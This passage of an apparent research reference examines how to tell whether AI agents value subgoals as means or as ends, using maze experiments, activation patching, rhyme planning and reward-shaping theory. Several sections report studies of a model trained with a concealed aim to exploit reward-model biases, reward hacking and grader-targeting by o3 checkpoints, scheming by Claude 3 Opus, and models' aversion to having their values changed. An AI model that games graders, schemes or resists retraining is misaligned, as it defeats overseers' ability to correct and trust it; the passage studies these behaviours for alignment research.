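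Language also introduces a new source of error, because a model can say that a subgoal serves an end when that link plays no part in its choice. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote explanations that rationalised it. Similarly, a model could write "I am fetching the key because it opens the door" and be right that the key opens the door, even if it would have fetched the key anyway.

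The ends that agents state are no more reliable as evidence. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) collected stated goals from agents that managed simulated investment portfolios, in runs where the goal switched partway. At the end, some agents stated the goal in their instructions, such as low emissions, some stated the competing goal, such as profit, and others stated a mixture. When goal switching alone had caused an agent's stated goal to drift, the agent almost always stated a mixture. We would expect this if a former means had acquired value of its own, but also if the agent were fairly summarizing its whole history.

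### A key with nothing to open

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes tests of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, in mazes with keys. The model receives the whole maze as a grid of symbols, writes out its reasoning and chooses one move at a time. It picks up a key by moving onto its square.

| Maze | Runs in which it picks up the key | Runs in which it reaches the goal |
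|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| No door, so the key is useless | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |

The first two mazes come close to a link test. The model usually ignores the key when there is no door, so most of the key's effect on the model's moves depends on the door. But 75 per cent of the model's non-optimal moves in the maze without a door went towards the key. The researchers conjecture that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, which would be a stored value, and that the task in the prompt does not always suppress this association.

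The 75 per cent figure is less striking than it looks, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves usually bring an agent closer to any given square. The figure also describes few moves, since 97.2 per cent of the model's moves were optimal.

The prompt could also explain the 17 per cent. It describes how keys and doors work and includes a warning, marked as important, that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. A model that misinterpreted this warning might fetch the key because it wrongly represented the key as necessary. The key's value would then still be instrumental, even though it rested on a mistake.

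In the third maze, taking the key doesn't lengthen the route. Even a tiny stored value could settle a choice between equally short routes, so a rate of 67.3 per cent is compatible with a much weaker preference for the key than it suggests. The researchers also ran the maze without the key, but the published comparison omits the most important number, which is how often the model took the same route in that version.

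These percentages measure how often choices were made, so none of them is a computed share. The goal also keeps its full value in every maze, so the mazes don't test the end condition.

### What the probes read before and after reasoning

The same researchers trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of its reasoning, just before it moves. One set of probes was trained to reconstruct the maze. A small neural network correctly identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares from the activations before reasoning. On grids 11 squares wide, it identified 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The neural network rarely missed the goal square, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too.

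After reasoning, overall accuracy in reading the maze fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, while accuracy for the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Before reasoning, a probe recovered the next five moves without a mistake 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing, and it did so less often after reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the maze to the choice of its next step. If so, the best time to patch the end is before or during the reasoning.

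They also worked out which moves would be best in the decoded maze, errors included. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. This is encouraging, because an agent that acts on a representation should make mistakes that follow from the errors in it. But one or two of the four moves are optimal on most squares, so a wrong map would match some of these moves by chance.

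None of this shows whether the network computed the key's value or stored it, because network B could represent the gem just as well without using it to compute the key's value. Researchers have to change the represented end to find out.

The researchers patched in activity from mazes where the goal or agent had been moved. Replacing one layer at a time had no effect. Replacing all layers at once changed the action, provided that the patch covered the maze's symbols or the last token before the move. In a control where both mazes required the same move, the action stayed the same in all 144 runs.

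The successful patches do not isolate the represented end. Replacing every layer's activity at the maze symbols is nearly the same as showing the model another maze, and replacing it just before the move may only copy a finished decision. The single-layer patches might have isolated the end, but their failure does not show that the model ignores the goal, since later layers may have compensated.

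### Editing the reasoning and editing the activations

Several of the same researchers studied the key-and-door task again with the same model. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,194 decisions in a maze nine squares wide. To follow how a decision formed, they cut off the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately.

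The choice typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the choice appeared in words at an identifiable point in the reasoning, and in nearly all of these the forced choice had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. A sentence near the end such as "so I should get the key" may therefore report a decision without causing it.

Earlier text strongly influences the model's choice. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the model's reasoning from another, in which it had chosen a different move. The model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the prompt. They also inserted a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This always changed the forced choice when the probability of the model's eventual move was still below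 0.7, and changed it 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 per cent of cases.

Editing the activations was much less effective. The researchers edited activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where a probe could measure how settled the model's choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, as often as adding a random direction of the same length. Swapping a small subspace never produced the intended move, while swapping the whole state did so 20.8 per cent of the time at the best layer.

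The content of the edits matters more for the criterion than whether they were made in words or activations. The inserted sentence named a move, so it resembles the misleading patches that change the action directly. A sentence about the end would state that reaching the goal no longer has any value, and one about the link would state that the door is already open. If the model computes the key's value, either sentence should make it leave the key, while a sentence about some other door should not. Researchers would have to insert these sentences before the model makes its choice.

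Such a test would still have to allow for a model that has information but does not act on it. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it. The researchers looked at 682 points where the preferred move changed during reasoning. At least one of six reports about the maze changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, at only 14 of those points.

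Okcu and colleagues also estimated how much value the model's moves lost relative to its own decoded beliefs. The loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. These figures are hard to interpret because the model's values were themselves inferred from its moves. The inferred values predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves.

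### Words that lead up to a rhyme

The most persuasive edits to an end in a language model come from poetry. Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity representing the planned last word, "rabbit", was already present at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

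Here, the rhyme word is the end and the earlier words are steps towards it. The prompt stayed the same, so the edit tests the end condition and supports the path condition. In a random sample of 25 poems, planting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the line end in the planted word 70 per cent of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

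As Maar and colleagues point out, this evidence consists of a small number of examples from one closed model. They looked for the same effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged the model's activity after first lines with each rhyme, subtracted one average from the other, and added the difference at a single token while the model wrote. Without steering, one model followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

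To check that the earlier words prepare the rhyme, researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. After steering, the models favoured the new rhyme about as strongly, so steering had also changed the earlier words to better prepare the new rhyme.

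Where an edit is made affects what it shows. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, usually in the lower layers. At the line break, it worked well only in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. Ma and Rui found a similar split in *Where's the Plan?*: their probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, but patching showed that only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma relied on that information. An edit at the last word, "wing", may just make the model treat the first line as if it had ended in "light", which would be closer to changing the prompt than to changing a plan. The evidence for a separately represented end is therefore much better in the Gemma models than in the other open models.

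A successful edit may also create a state that the model never uses on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines this with a model that tracks a state through a list of moves. After an edit, the model should apply the next move to the edited state according to the rules of the task. One could apply the same requirement to a planned rhyme by checking whether several later choices each follow from the edited word.

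The link condition is harder to test here, because the information that "like a" leads naturally to "rabbit" is in the weights. A simpler case from Maar and colleagues suggests a way to test it. They steered models towards answering a question with "heart" instead of "eye", and the models switched from "an" to "a" before writing the noun. Researchers could state in the prompt that, in an invented dialect, "an" comes before consonants and "a" before vowels. With "heart" still planned, a model that uses the link should then write "an", while one that has merely stored "a" as the companion of "heart" should still write "a".

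These experiments also don't measure how much the model values a rhyme. They replace one planned word with another, which is like swapping the gem for a coin of equal worth, so they provide little evidence about the size condition.

### Behaviour aimed at a reward model

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a program that scores answers roughly as people would. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the hidden aim of exploiting reward models' flaws. They first trained it on fictional documents describing reward models with certain biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases but not others, and penalised it for mentioning the biases.

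The model came to exploit the remaining biases too. According to the documents, one was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers never trained the model to add such verses, yet it added them more and more often during training. It also became more likely to exploit new biases described in the prompt.

A separate stored value for each trained behaviour cannot explain why the model writes the verses. Training did not reward the verses as such, so the model's tendency to write them must depend on the information that reward models score them highly. The model's behaviour also changes when the prompt supplies a new bias at runtime, which is good evidence for the link condition.

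Researchers then found activity inside the same model that represents the biases. It was present in all of 100 short conversations, whatever their subject, but in only 1 of the 100 texts without the conversational format. Suppressing this activity and some related activity reduced the probability that the model would begin a verse about its poem from about 48 to 12 per cent. In a conversation about law schools, the model either told the user to call the emergency services when witnessing a crime (an untrained bias) or urged the user to vote (a trained one). Suppression reduced the first response from 42 to 6 per cent and the second from 56 per cent to zero.

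When a user asked for the best ingredient for soup, by contrast, the model answered "chocolate" mainly because activity related to cooking promoted the word directly, without going through the biases. Training had rewarded this behaviour many times. But suppressing the representation of the biases still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the model needed both routes together to choose "chocolate", much as in network C.

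It is less certain whether the model represents a high score as its *end*. The suppressed activity represents what reward models score highly, which is mostly the link. The model may have learned that assistants like itself do whatever is on the list of reward-model biases, without also aiming for a high score. Either way, its behaviour would generalise to new items on the list. To separate these explanations by devaluation, researchers could convince the model that no reward model will ever score the conversation, or that high scores no longer matter, without changing its information about the biases. If it kept adding verses, it would be following the list for its own sake.

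### Reward as an aim or a collection of tastes

The debate over *reward hacking* involves the same uncertainty. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, for example by writing code that handles only the cases the tests check. The model may represent reward as an end and work out how to get it. It may instead have acquired separate preferences, such as for passing tests or giving flattering answers, each of which was rewarded at some point in training.

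As with networks A and B, training can't separate these two kinds of model if both behave in the way that earns high reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds a third kind, a *schemer*, which seeks reward only to survive training and pursue some later goal. In this account, a motivation towards X favours actions that the model believes will lead to X, which is close to the first two conditions of the criterion. But the account is meant to predict behaviour, and the paper doesn't claim that the network contains separate parts for motives or beliefs.

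The best argument for a general aim is that it helps in new situations. A model that aims at reward can work out what will score well in a task without tests, where a preference for passing tests is no help. Each time the general aim helps in this way during training, it gains influence over the model's behavior. It may also take fewer parameters to store than a long list of specific preferences.

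On the other hand, developers may use only a few kinds of reward, so one taste for each is enough. Tastes also act faster, because the model doesn't have to reason about reward. Training is also far from a perfect selection process. Many models probably finish it without ever trying some of the hacks that would have earned reward, and they stay closer to the text they first learned from than a pure reward-seeker would.

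Developers can distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that values passing tests for its own sake by credibly offering the model high reward for doing something useless or harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train the habit out. A model that values passing tests has no reason to accept unless the offer involves tests. This is a link test in which the offer connects reward to a behaviour that never led to reward in training.

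There is already plenty of evidence that language models attend to graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports on two training checkpoints of a model in OpenAI's o3 line. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of runs, and their final actions targeted it in 39 to 42 per cent. They therefore targeted the grader without writing about it in at least 7 per cent of runs. On some tests, models in this line also searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of runs.

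A represented goal of getting reward explains these actions better than a preference for tidy code or flattery does. The actions could still come from a narrower habit, learned in training, of opening grading files whenever the model can access them. The model's written reasoning about graders is evidence against such a habit only if that reasoning influences the action.

The paper also reports a finding by Anthropic that bears more directly on the criterion. Steering a model against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. The researchers changed something like an end and saw an effect on the actions that serve it. But a representation of the grader may contain information about *how* the grader scores, which belongs to the link, as well as how much the score matters. A cleaner edit would reduce how much the score matters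 and leave the model's knowledge of the grader intact. The model should then still be able to say what would score well, but be less likely to do it.

The test result helps predict what a more capable model would do. A model that represents reward as its aim would look for new ways to get it as its abilities grew, including ways nobody had seen in training. A model with only a collection of tastes is less likely to make competent plans of that kind, although some combinations of tastes could still be dangerous.

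### Preferences over means and resistance to retraining

Researchers can also ask a model which outcomes it prefers and check whether it values means according to the ends they are likely to produce. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this with 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final ones. For example, one starting state might lead to the good final state 70 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. If the good final state is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a planner should value the starting states at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' preferences came closer to this pattern. When the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, the pattern disappeared.

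That result is weaker evidence of computed value than it seems. In ordinary text, people praise states that tend to lead to good things. A model could learn from this praise to store a suitable value for each starting state, and its preferences would then match realistic probabilities without any calculation at runtime. If anything, the failure with unrealistic probabilities suggests stored values.

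An internal version of the test would need a value signal, and there are two candidates. *Utility Engineering* found that linear probes can predict a model's preferences from its activations, more accurately in larger models. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) found a few coordinates in the activations that predict expected success, and others that predict how much a reasoning step changes that expectation. On average, the first group predicted success better than the model's own stated confidence. But expected success isn't quite the same as how strongly a model favours a subgoal. Picking up a needed key should raise the expected success of any competent agent, including one that would have picked up a useless key just as readily.

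The distinction matters especially in practice when a model resists retraining. It may resist because its present values lead to outcomes it favours, or it may resist being changed regardless of the outcome. *Utility Engineering* asked models to rate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. The paper notes that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

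This pattern gives some support to the instrumental reading, although the study was not designed to separate the two readings. An objection based on what the model would lose should grow with the strength of the preference, roughly as the size condition requires, whereas a flat objection to any change would not. But people also write with more alarm about losing their deepest convictions, and a model could have stored that attitude from their text.

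Changing the consequences would be more informative. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that Claude 3 Opus schemes for the sake of animal welfare in some contexts and long-run harmlessness in others. Researchers could tell such a model that retraining will weaken its concern for animals, and in half the cases add that the retrained version will never handle anything that affects an animal. If the model resists only to protect animals, it should not resist in those cases, provided it believes what it is told. If it resists just as strongly, its resistance does not depend on that consequence, and the researchers would have to check whether the resistance serves another end before calling it terminal.

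## Stored values, ends built into the weights and other hard cases

Even when the test works perfectly, its verdict can be disputed. The criterion counts Network B's stored value of 7.29 for the key as terminal, but B would lose that value if training resumed with worthless gems. It seems odd to give it the same label as a value that such training would never remove.

How quickly B would lose the value depends on how it learns. Suppose it uses Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value for each action and, after every step, moves that value towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The four actions on the way to the gem start with values of 7.29 for picking up the key, then 8.1, 9 and 10. Even if each update replaces the old value completely, the first wasted trip corrects only the last action, whose value falls from 10 to 0. Each later trip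 corrects the action one step further back, so picking up the key keeps its value of 7.29 through three wasted trips and loses it on the fourth. A planner would have had to revise only the worth of the gem. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, describe this as the general weakness of stored values, because each one sums up a long stretch of the future and a local change in the world therefore puts many of them out of date.

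If the developers had also given the agent a reward of 2 each time it picked up the key, the key's value would start at 9.29, fall to 2 after four wasted trips, and stay there. Retraining therefore distinguishes a value left over from an earlier purpose from one that the reward itself maintains. But this distinction describes the network that would exist after retraining. The network in use has fixed weights and goes on collecting keys however many trips it wastes. The best reply to the objection is to keep the verdict and report the effect of retraining separately.

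### When the reward pays for the means

Developers seldom intend to reward a means for its own sake, but they can easily do so when they learn the reward from people's choices, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) explains. Someone who compares two clips of the maze, one ending with the agent holding the key and the other at a blank wall, will prefer the first because the key leads to the gem. Common methods assume that the viewer judges only what happens within the clip, so they assign reward to holding the key. The paper proves that if people compare single steps from the same state and judge them by what they expect to follow, with enough comparisons the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

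The paper's main example shows how little of this mixing it takes to do harm. There are three states in a row:

- The *common state* pays nothing, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- The *means* costs 1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The *goal* pays M and sends the agent back to the common state.

An agent that always moves on earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step on average. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.99/1.02, or about 0.97. An agent that stays at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

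Suppose the learned reward gives the means 5 instead of −1. Staying there appears to earn 5 per step, while going round the loop appears to earn 0.01 × 105/1.02, or about 1.03. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays at the means forever and actually earns −1 per step. With these numbers, the same happens whenever the learned reward for the means exceeds about 0.99, which is less than 1 per cent of the reward for the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, leads to this outcome once M is large enough and ε small enough.

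Rewarding useful steps may not lead the agent along the path a person would take. The result depends on whether the agent treats the values of those steps as forecasts or receives them as rewards. In the example, being at the means has a value about 97 higher than being in the common state, and being at the goal about 99 higher. If the agent treats these numbers as forecasts, it moves from the means to the goal, because 99 is more than 97. If it receives them as rewards, it stays at the means, because it can collect the 97 again at every step.

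Under the criterion, the word "terminal" covers both a stored forecast, such as network B's 7.29, and a reward for having the key. Once B has the key, the next action has a higher stored value, so B goes on to the door and, in a maze like the ones it trained in, still reaches the gem. An agent that treats having the key as a reward may never try the door. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by placing the agent at the subgoal, leaving the end intact, and seeing whether it continues towards the end.

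A real agent has failed this test. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in 2018 climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It could collect the learned reward for the top rung indefinitely, whereas completing the level ended the game.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only the three-state example, and they rely on intuition to extend the idea to realistic settings. One hypothetical is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. The therapist earns learned reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and loses the patient once the treatment works, so it never moves on to longer exercises. Another is a system that people want to shut down. If it earns learned reward for steps towards shutdown, it has a reason to keep taking steps and never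 finish. They describe such a system as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. That description seems wrong under the criterion, because the steps towards shutdown are what have terminal value. If the system works out that staying on lets it take more of them, staying on is a means.

### A bonus and a head start

A reward for a useful step can lead an agent to repeat that step instead of pursuing the end, though it does not have to. Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 4.5 for picking up the key and can put it down again at no cost. Picking it up on every second step indefinitely is worth 4.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 23.7, whereas picking it up once and fetching the gem is worth only 4.5 + 7.29 = 11.79, so the agent does better by staying with the key. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the similar example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn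 to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The developer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for every move from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 5 whenever the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after it has the gem. Picking up the key then earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Dropping it costs 5 one step later, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the agent gains nothing by juggling. If it goes for the gem instead, it pays 0.5 on each of the next two steps and 5 on the last. The discounted total is

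4.5 − 0.45 − 0.405 − 3.645 = 0

The bonus can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour in every environment.

One might still think that an agent with a bonus for keys must end up placing some terminal value on them. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives a reason to doubt it. Take two Q-learners in the maze. One gets the bonus and starts with every stored value at 0. The other gets no bonus but has a head start, in that the potential is already part of its stored values, so every action it can take while holding the key starts at 5. After each step, a Q-learner adjusts its stored value in proportion to an error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next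 action, minus the old value. For the first two steps, the errors are:

| Step | Learner with the bonus | Learner with the head start |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the key | 4.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 4.5 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| Walks to the door | −0.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −0.5 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |

Wiewiora proved by induction that the errors stay equal as long as both learners have the same experiences. Their stored values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a given state. Almost all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on how the values of different actions in that state differ from each other, so both learners choose each action with the same probability.

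The developers' records would show that they rewarded only one of the two learners for picking up keys. Yet the learners behave identically throughout training, and once they have learned the maze, neither favours keys beyond what the gem justifies. A history of reward for a subgoal is therefore poor evidence that the subgoal has become an end.

The result also affects how researchers should measure value. After training, moving towards the door with the key in hand has a stored value of 8.1 in the learner with the head start and 3.1 in the learner with the bonus. This discrepancy disappears when researchers compare each learner's values for different actions in the same state. If they compared only the raw figures, they would wrongly conclude that the first learner valued its position far more.

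Both theorems about the two learners concern tables with a separate entry for each state and action. In a neural network, every adjustment for one state affects the values of others, and nobody can raise all the initial values by exactly the right amounts. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions for the equivalence as "unrealistically strict". *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that even a perfect potential, equal to the true value of each state, helps an agent recognise good actions only if the agent's initial values are suitable, and that these are hard to set in deep networks. A bonus and a head start may therefore well leave different traces in a real network, although the equivalence shows that they don't have to.

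### Network D and the stored forecast

Network D, which multiplies a stored forecast of 0.729 by the gem's current worth, uses a small version of the *successor representation*. The idea goes back to Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. For each state s, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other state s̃, counting later visits for less:

M(s, s̃) = E[Σ γᵗ × 1(sₜ₊₁ = s̃)]

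The sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the term 1(…) equals 1 when the agent is in s̃ at that step and 0 otherwise. To find the value of s, the agent multiplies the forecast for each state s̃ by the current reward in that state and adds up the results.

Standing next to the key, D has a forecast of 1 for holding it, 0.9 for reaching the door, 0.81 for standing in the open doorway and 0.729 for getting the gem. The table compares D with a planner when both receive news without any new experience of keys:

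| News | Planner | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| The gem is worthless | 0 | 0 |
| The key works half the time | 3.645 | 7.29 |
| A coin worth 5 lies in the open doorway | 11.34 | 11.34 |
| A coin worth 100 lies behind a second door, as far away as the gem | 72.9 | 7.29 |

In the last row, we assume that the key also opens the second door, the agent can go through only one door, and D never used the second door in training. D's forecast of reaching the coin is therefore 0. Because D multiplies the reward by this forecast, even an enormous reward adds nothing. D thus passes the end test only for ends it regularly reached in training.

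D fails the link test, but it would be wrong to conclude that it has no link. The 0.729 is itself information about what the key leads to. If researchers found where the network holds that number and halved it, the key's value would halve too. News about the lock has no effect because it doesn't reach the stored number. Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation as a compilation of the agent's knowledge about single steps. With T as the table of one-step probabilities and I as the identity matrix, the whole table of forecasts is

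M = T(I − γT)⁻¹

D's forecasts combine the individual steps into totals, so they don't contain "this key opens this door" as a separate fact that D could correct from new information. D can learn that the route has changed only by walking it again.

It is better to report both that the key's value to D depends on the gem's worth and that the link behind that value no longer responds to new information. Saying only that the value is not instrumental leaves most of this out.

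People sometimes behave like network D. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues report two experiments in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* in which participants adjusted more readily to changes in rewards than to changes in the sequence of events. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested this in more detail in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*. In one part of the study, 130 light drinkers searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash. They first learned which of four paths paid best. They then started partway along and found that either the rewards or the connections between places had changed. Finally, they chose again from the beginning.

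Participants often switched paths when the rewards had changed. When the connections had changed, they switched no more often than in a control condition where they had no reason to. A successor representation predicts both results. But participants also switched when a new reward had appeared in a place they had learned to avoid, like the coin behind the second door, and a plain successor representation predicts that they would not.

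Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. Participants may have planned but learned about connections more slowly than about rewards. Or they may have stored forecasts that assumed a random choice at every turn and so included places they normally avoided. The second explanation fitted the choices somewhat better. Participants also responded faster after a change in connections (529 milliseconds on average) than after a change in rewards (576 milliseconds), which a step-by-step search does not easily explain. The researchers say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is correct. In a virtual bar, both light and heavy drinkers seemed to rely more on simple stored values, which suggests that the share of a value that is computed can vary with the setting, even within one person.

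### An end with nothing to patch

The opposite arrangement to D's is at least as likely in a trained network. If the gem was worth 10 in every training maze, the network had no need for any activity that represents its worth. It could build the 10 into its weights and compute

V = 7.29 × p

Call this network E. It represents whether the key works, and nothing else that matters to the key's value.

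| Network | Gem worthless | Key works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.645 |
| B | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| D | 0 | 7.29 |
| E | 7.29 | 3.645 |

Researchers will find no representation of the end in E to patch, so under the criterion the key's value does not come from the gem. But E leaves the key alone when someone changes the lock, so it doesn't seem to treat keys as ends.

Choosing a nearer end is part of the answer. E has the same formula as a network that assigns a fixed value of 10 to standing in the open doorway and works out that the key is a way to get there. The key then looks like a means to the doorway, whose value is stored. This fits E's behaviour well, since E goes for the key whenever the key opens the door, whatever is behind it. But it does not quite satisfy the end condition, because researchers still can't change the doorway's value without changing the weights.

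They could change the weights. But as with the Craftax transplants, an edit that lowers the key's value proves little on its own, because it would work on a stored value too. A better test is to check what else the edit changes. Suppose that a crowbar also opens the door but lies one step further away than the key, and that in other mazes a gem lies in the open, two actions from the agent. The values should be 6.56 for the crowbar and 9 for the gem. If all of them depend on one number for the gem's worth, halving it should give 3.65 for the key, 3.28 for the crowbar and 4.5 for the gem in the open, and should not change the value of a ladder that leads to a coin. In network B each object has its own stored value, so an edit that lowers the key's value should not affect the crowbar's.

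In a large network, nobody knows in advance which weights to change, but training can find them. Researchers could briefly train a copy of the network in mazes with no keys, crowbars or doors, where the gem lies in the open and is worthless. These mazes should also contain valuable coins, since the copy might otherwise learn to ignore everything. Researchers could then test the copy on locked doors. If the key's value has fallen along with the gem's, both probably depended on the same weights.

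Editing a weight shows how the original network is organised, but it produces a different network. The original E still fetches the key after being told that the gem is worthless, so anyone predicting what E will do when its task is cancelled should treat the key's value as if it were stored. Retraining E would be easier than this suggests, because correcting one number would correct the value of every object that leads to the gem.

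### An end or only a prediction

The criterion only works if researchers can recognise a representation of an end. But activity related to the gem might only encode a prediction that the gem will appear.

A patch's effect on the key's value cannot show whether the patched activity represents the gem's worth, g, or the chance of getting it, p. A planner computes the key's value as 0.729·g·p, so halving either g or p halves the result. A researcher who patched the activity for p, believing it to be the activity for g, would therefore see just what the end condition requires. A test with the gem in the open can distinguish the two, because the agent's readiness to go for the gem then still depends on its worth but no longer on whether the key works.

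Philosophers draw the general distinction in terms of *direction of fit*. According to *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, belief-like states track what is probable and should change to fit the world, while desire-like states track what is valuable to the agent, and the agent does well when the world comes to fit them. For example, a person who finds their pocket empty will stop believing their keys are in it, but if they want the keys there, they will start looking for them.

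Researchers could test this by showing the agent that someone has bricked up the door to the gem. Activity that represents a forecast of getting the gem should fall, while activity that represents the gem's worth should stay the same. The agent should also try another way in if there is one.

They could also patch in activity from a maze where the gem arrives without any effort from the agent. If the agent would get the gem at the same time with probability b without the key, and with probability p if it takes the key, then taking the key is worth

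0.729 × g × (p − b)

more than leaving it. When the gem is certain to come anyway, b equals p and the key adds nothing, whatever the gem is worth. So a stronger forecast that the gem is on its way should make a planner *less* interested in the key, while a higher estimate of its worth should make it more interested, except where the gem is coming regardless.

On some theories of the brain, there are not two kinds of state to separate. According to predictive processing, the brain predicts its sensory input and reduces its errors, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. A firm prediction that the arm is going up, for instance, makes it go up without a separate desire. *Active inference and speech motor control* describes a difficulty for this view. To move an arm accurately, a person has to track both where it is and where it should end up. A single prediction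 can't do both, because sensory evidence has to revise the estimate of the current position without changing the target. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) defend the approach by giving certain predictions, called *first priors*, priority over the rest. That may save the theory, but it also brings back a difference in role, because a prediction that has such priority and resists correction by evidence functions as an end. The experiment with the bricked-up door would classify it as one.

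The problem is most acute in language models, because they are trained to predict text and also write it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had activity for "rabbit" at the line break, that activity may have been a goal for the line or a forecast of how it would end. A model's forecast of its own next words tends to come true, so both readings fit the published edits. To separate them, researchers could wait for the "rabbit" activity to appear, then insert "His hunger was a powerful" as though the model had written it. Those words lead easily to "habit", which also rhymes. A forecast should then give way to "habit", whereas a goal should lead the model to steer the line back to "rabbit", even if that requires a less natural continuation. The result could lie in between, since a model may also drop a goal that becomes too awkward to reach.

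Philosophers disagree about how much more than this an end requires. Tim Schroeder's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire distinguishes three main accounts. The first holds that a desire essentially leads to action, the second that it involves pleasure, and the third that it makes reward-based learning possible. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses Robert Stalnaker's version of the first, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. An artificial agent can easily have desires under this definition, but the definition doesn't distinguish a means from an end, since networks A and B both desire the key in this sense during training. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* is more demanding and finds something like acting for reasons in systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead,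 a standard that network A would meet but B would not.

The criterion requires a state that represents the end's value, affects what the agent does, and does not weaken merely because the end seems unlikely. Applying it does not require a full theory of desire, and a state could meet these conditions without involving any feeling.

### When ends, means and beliefs do not come apart

The networks in this reference all have clearly separated parts, but a trained network may not. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith contrasts "clean" with "messy" goal-directedness. A clean agent has something like a slot for its goal and a general-purpose engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. A messy agent's apparent pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, and it is much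 harder to tell which parts are ends, subgoals, beliefs or skills.

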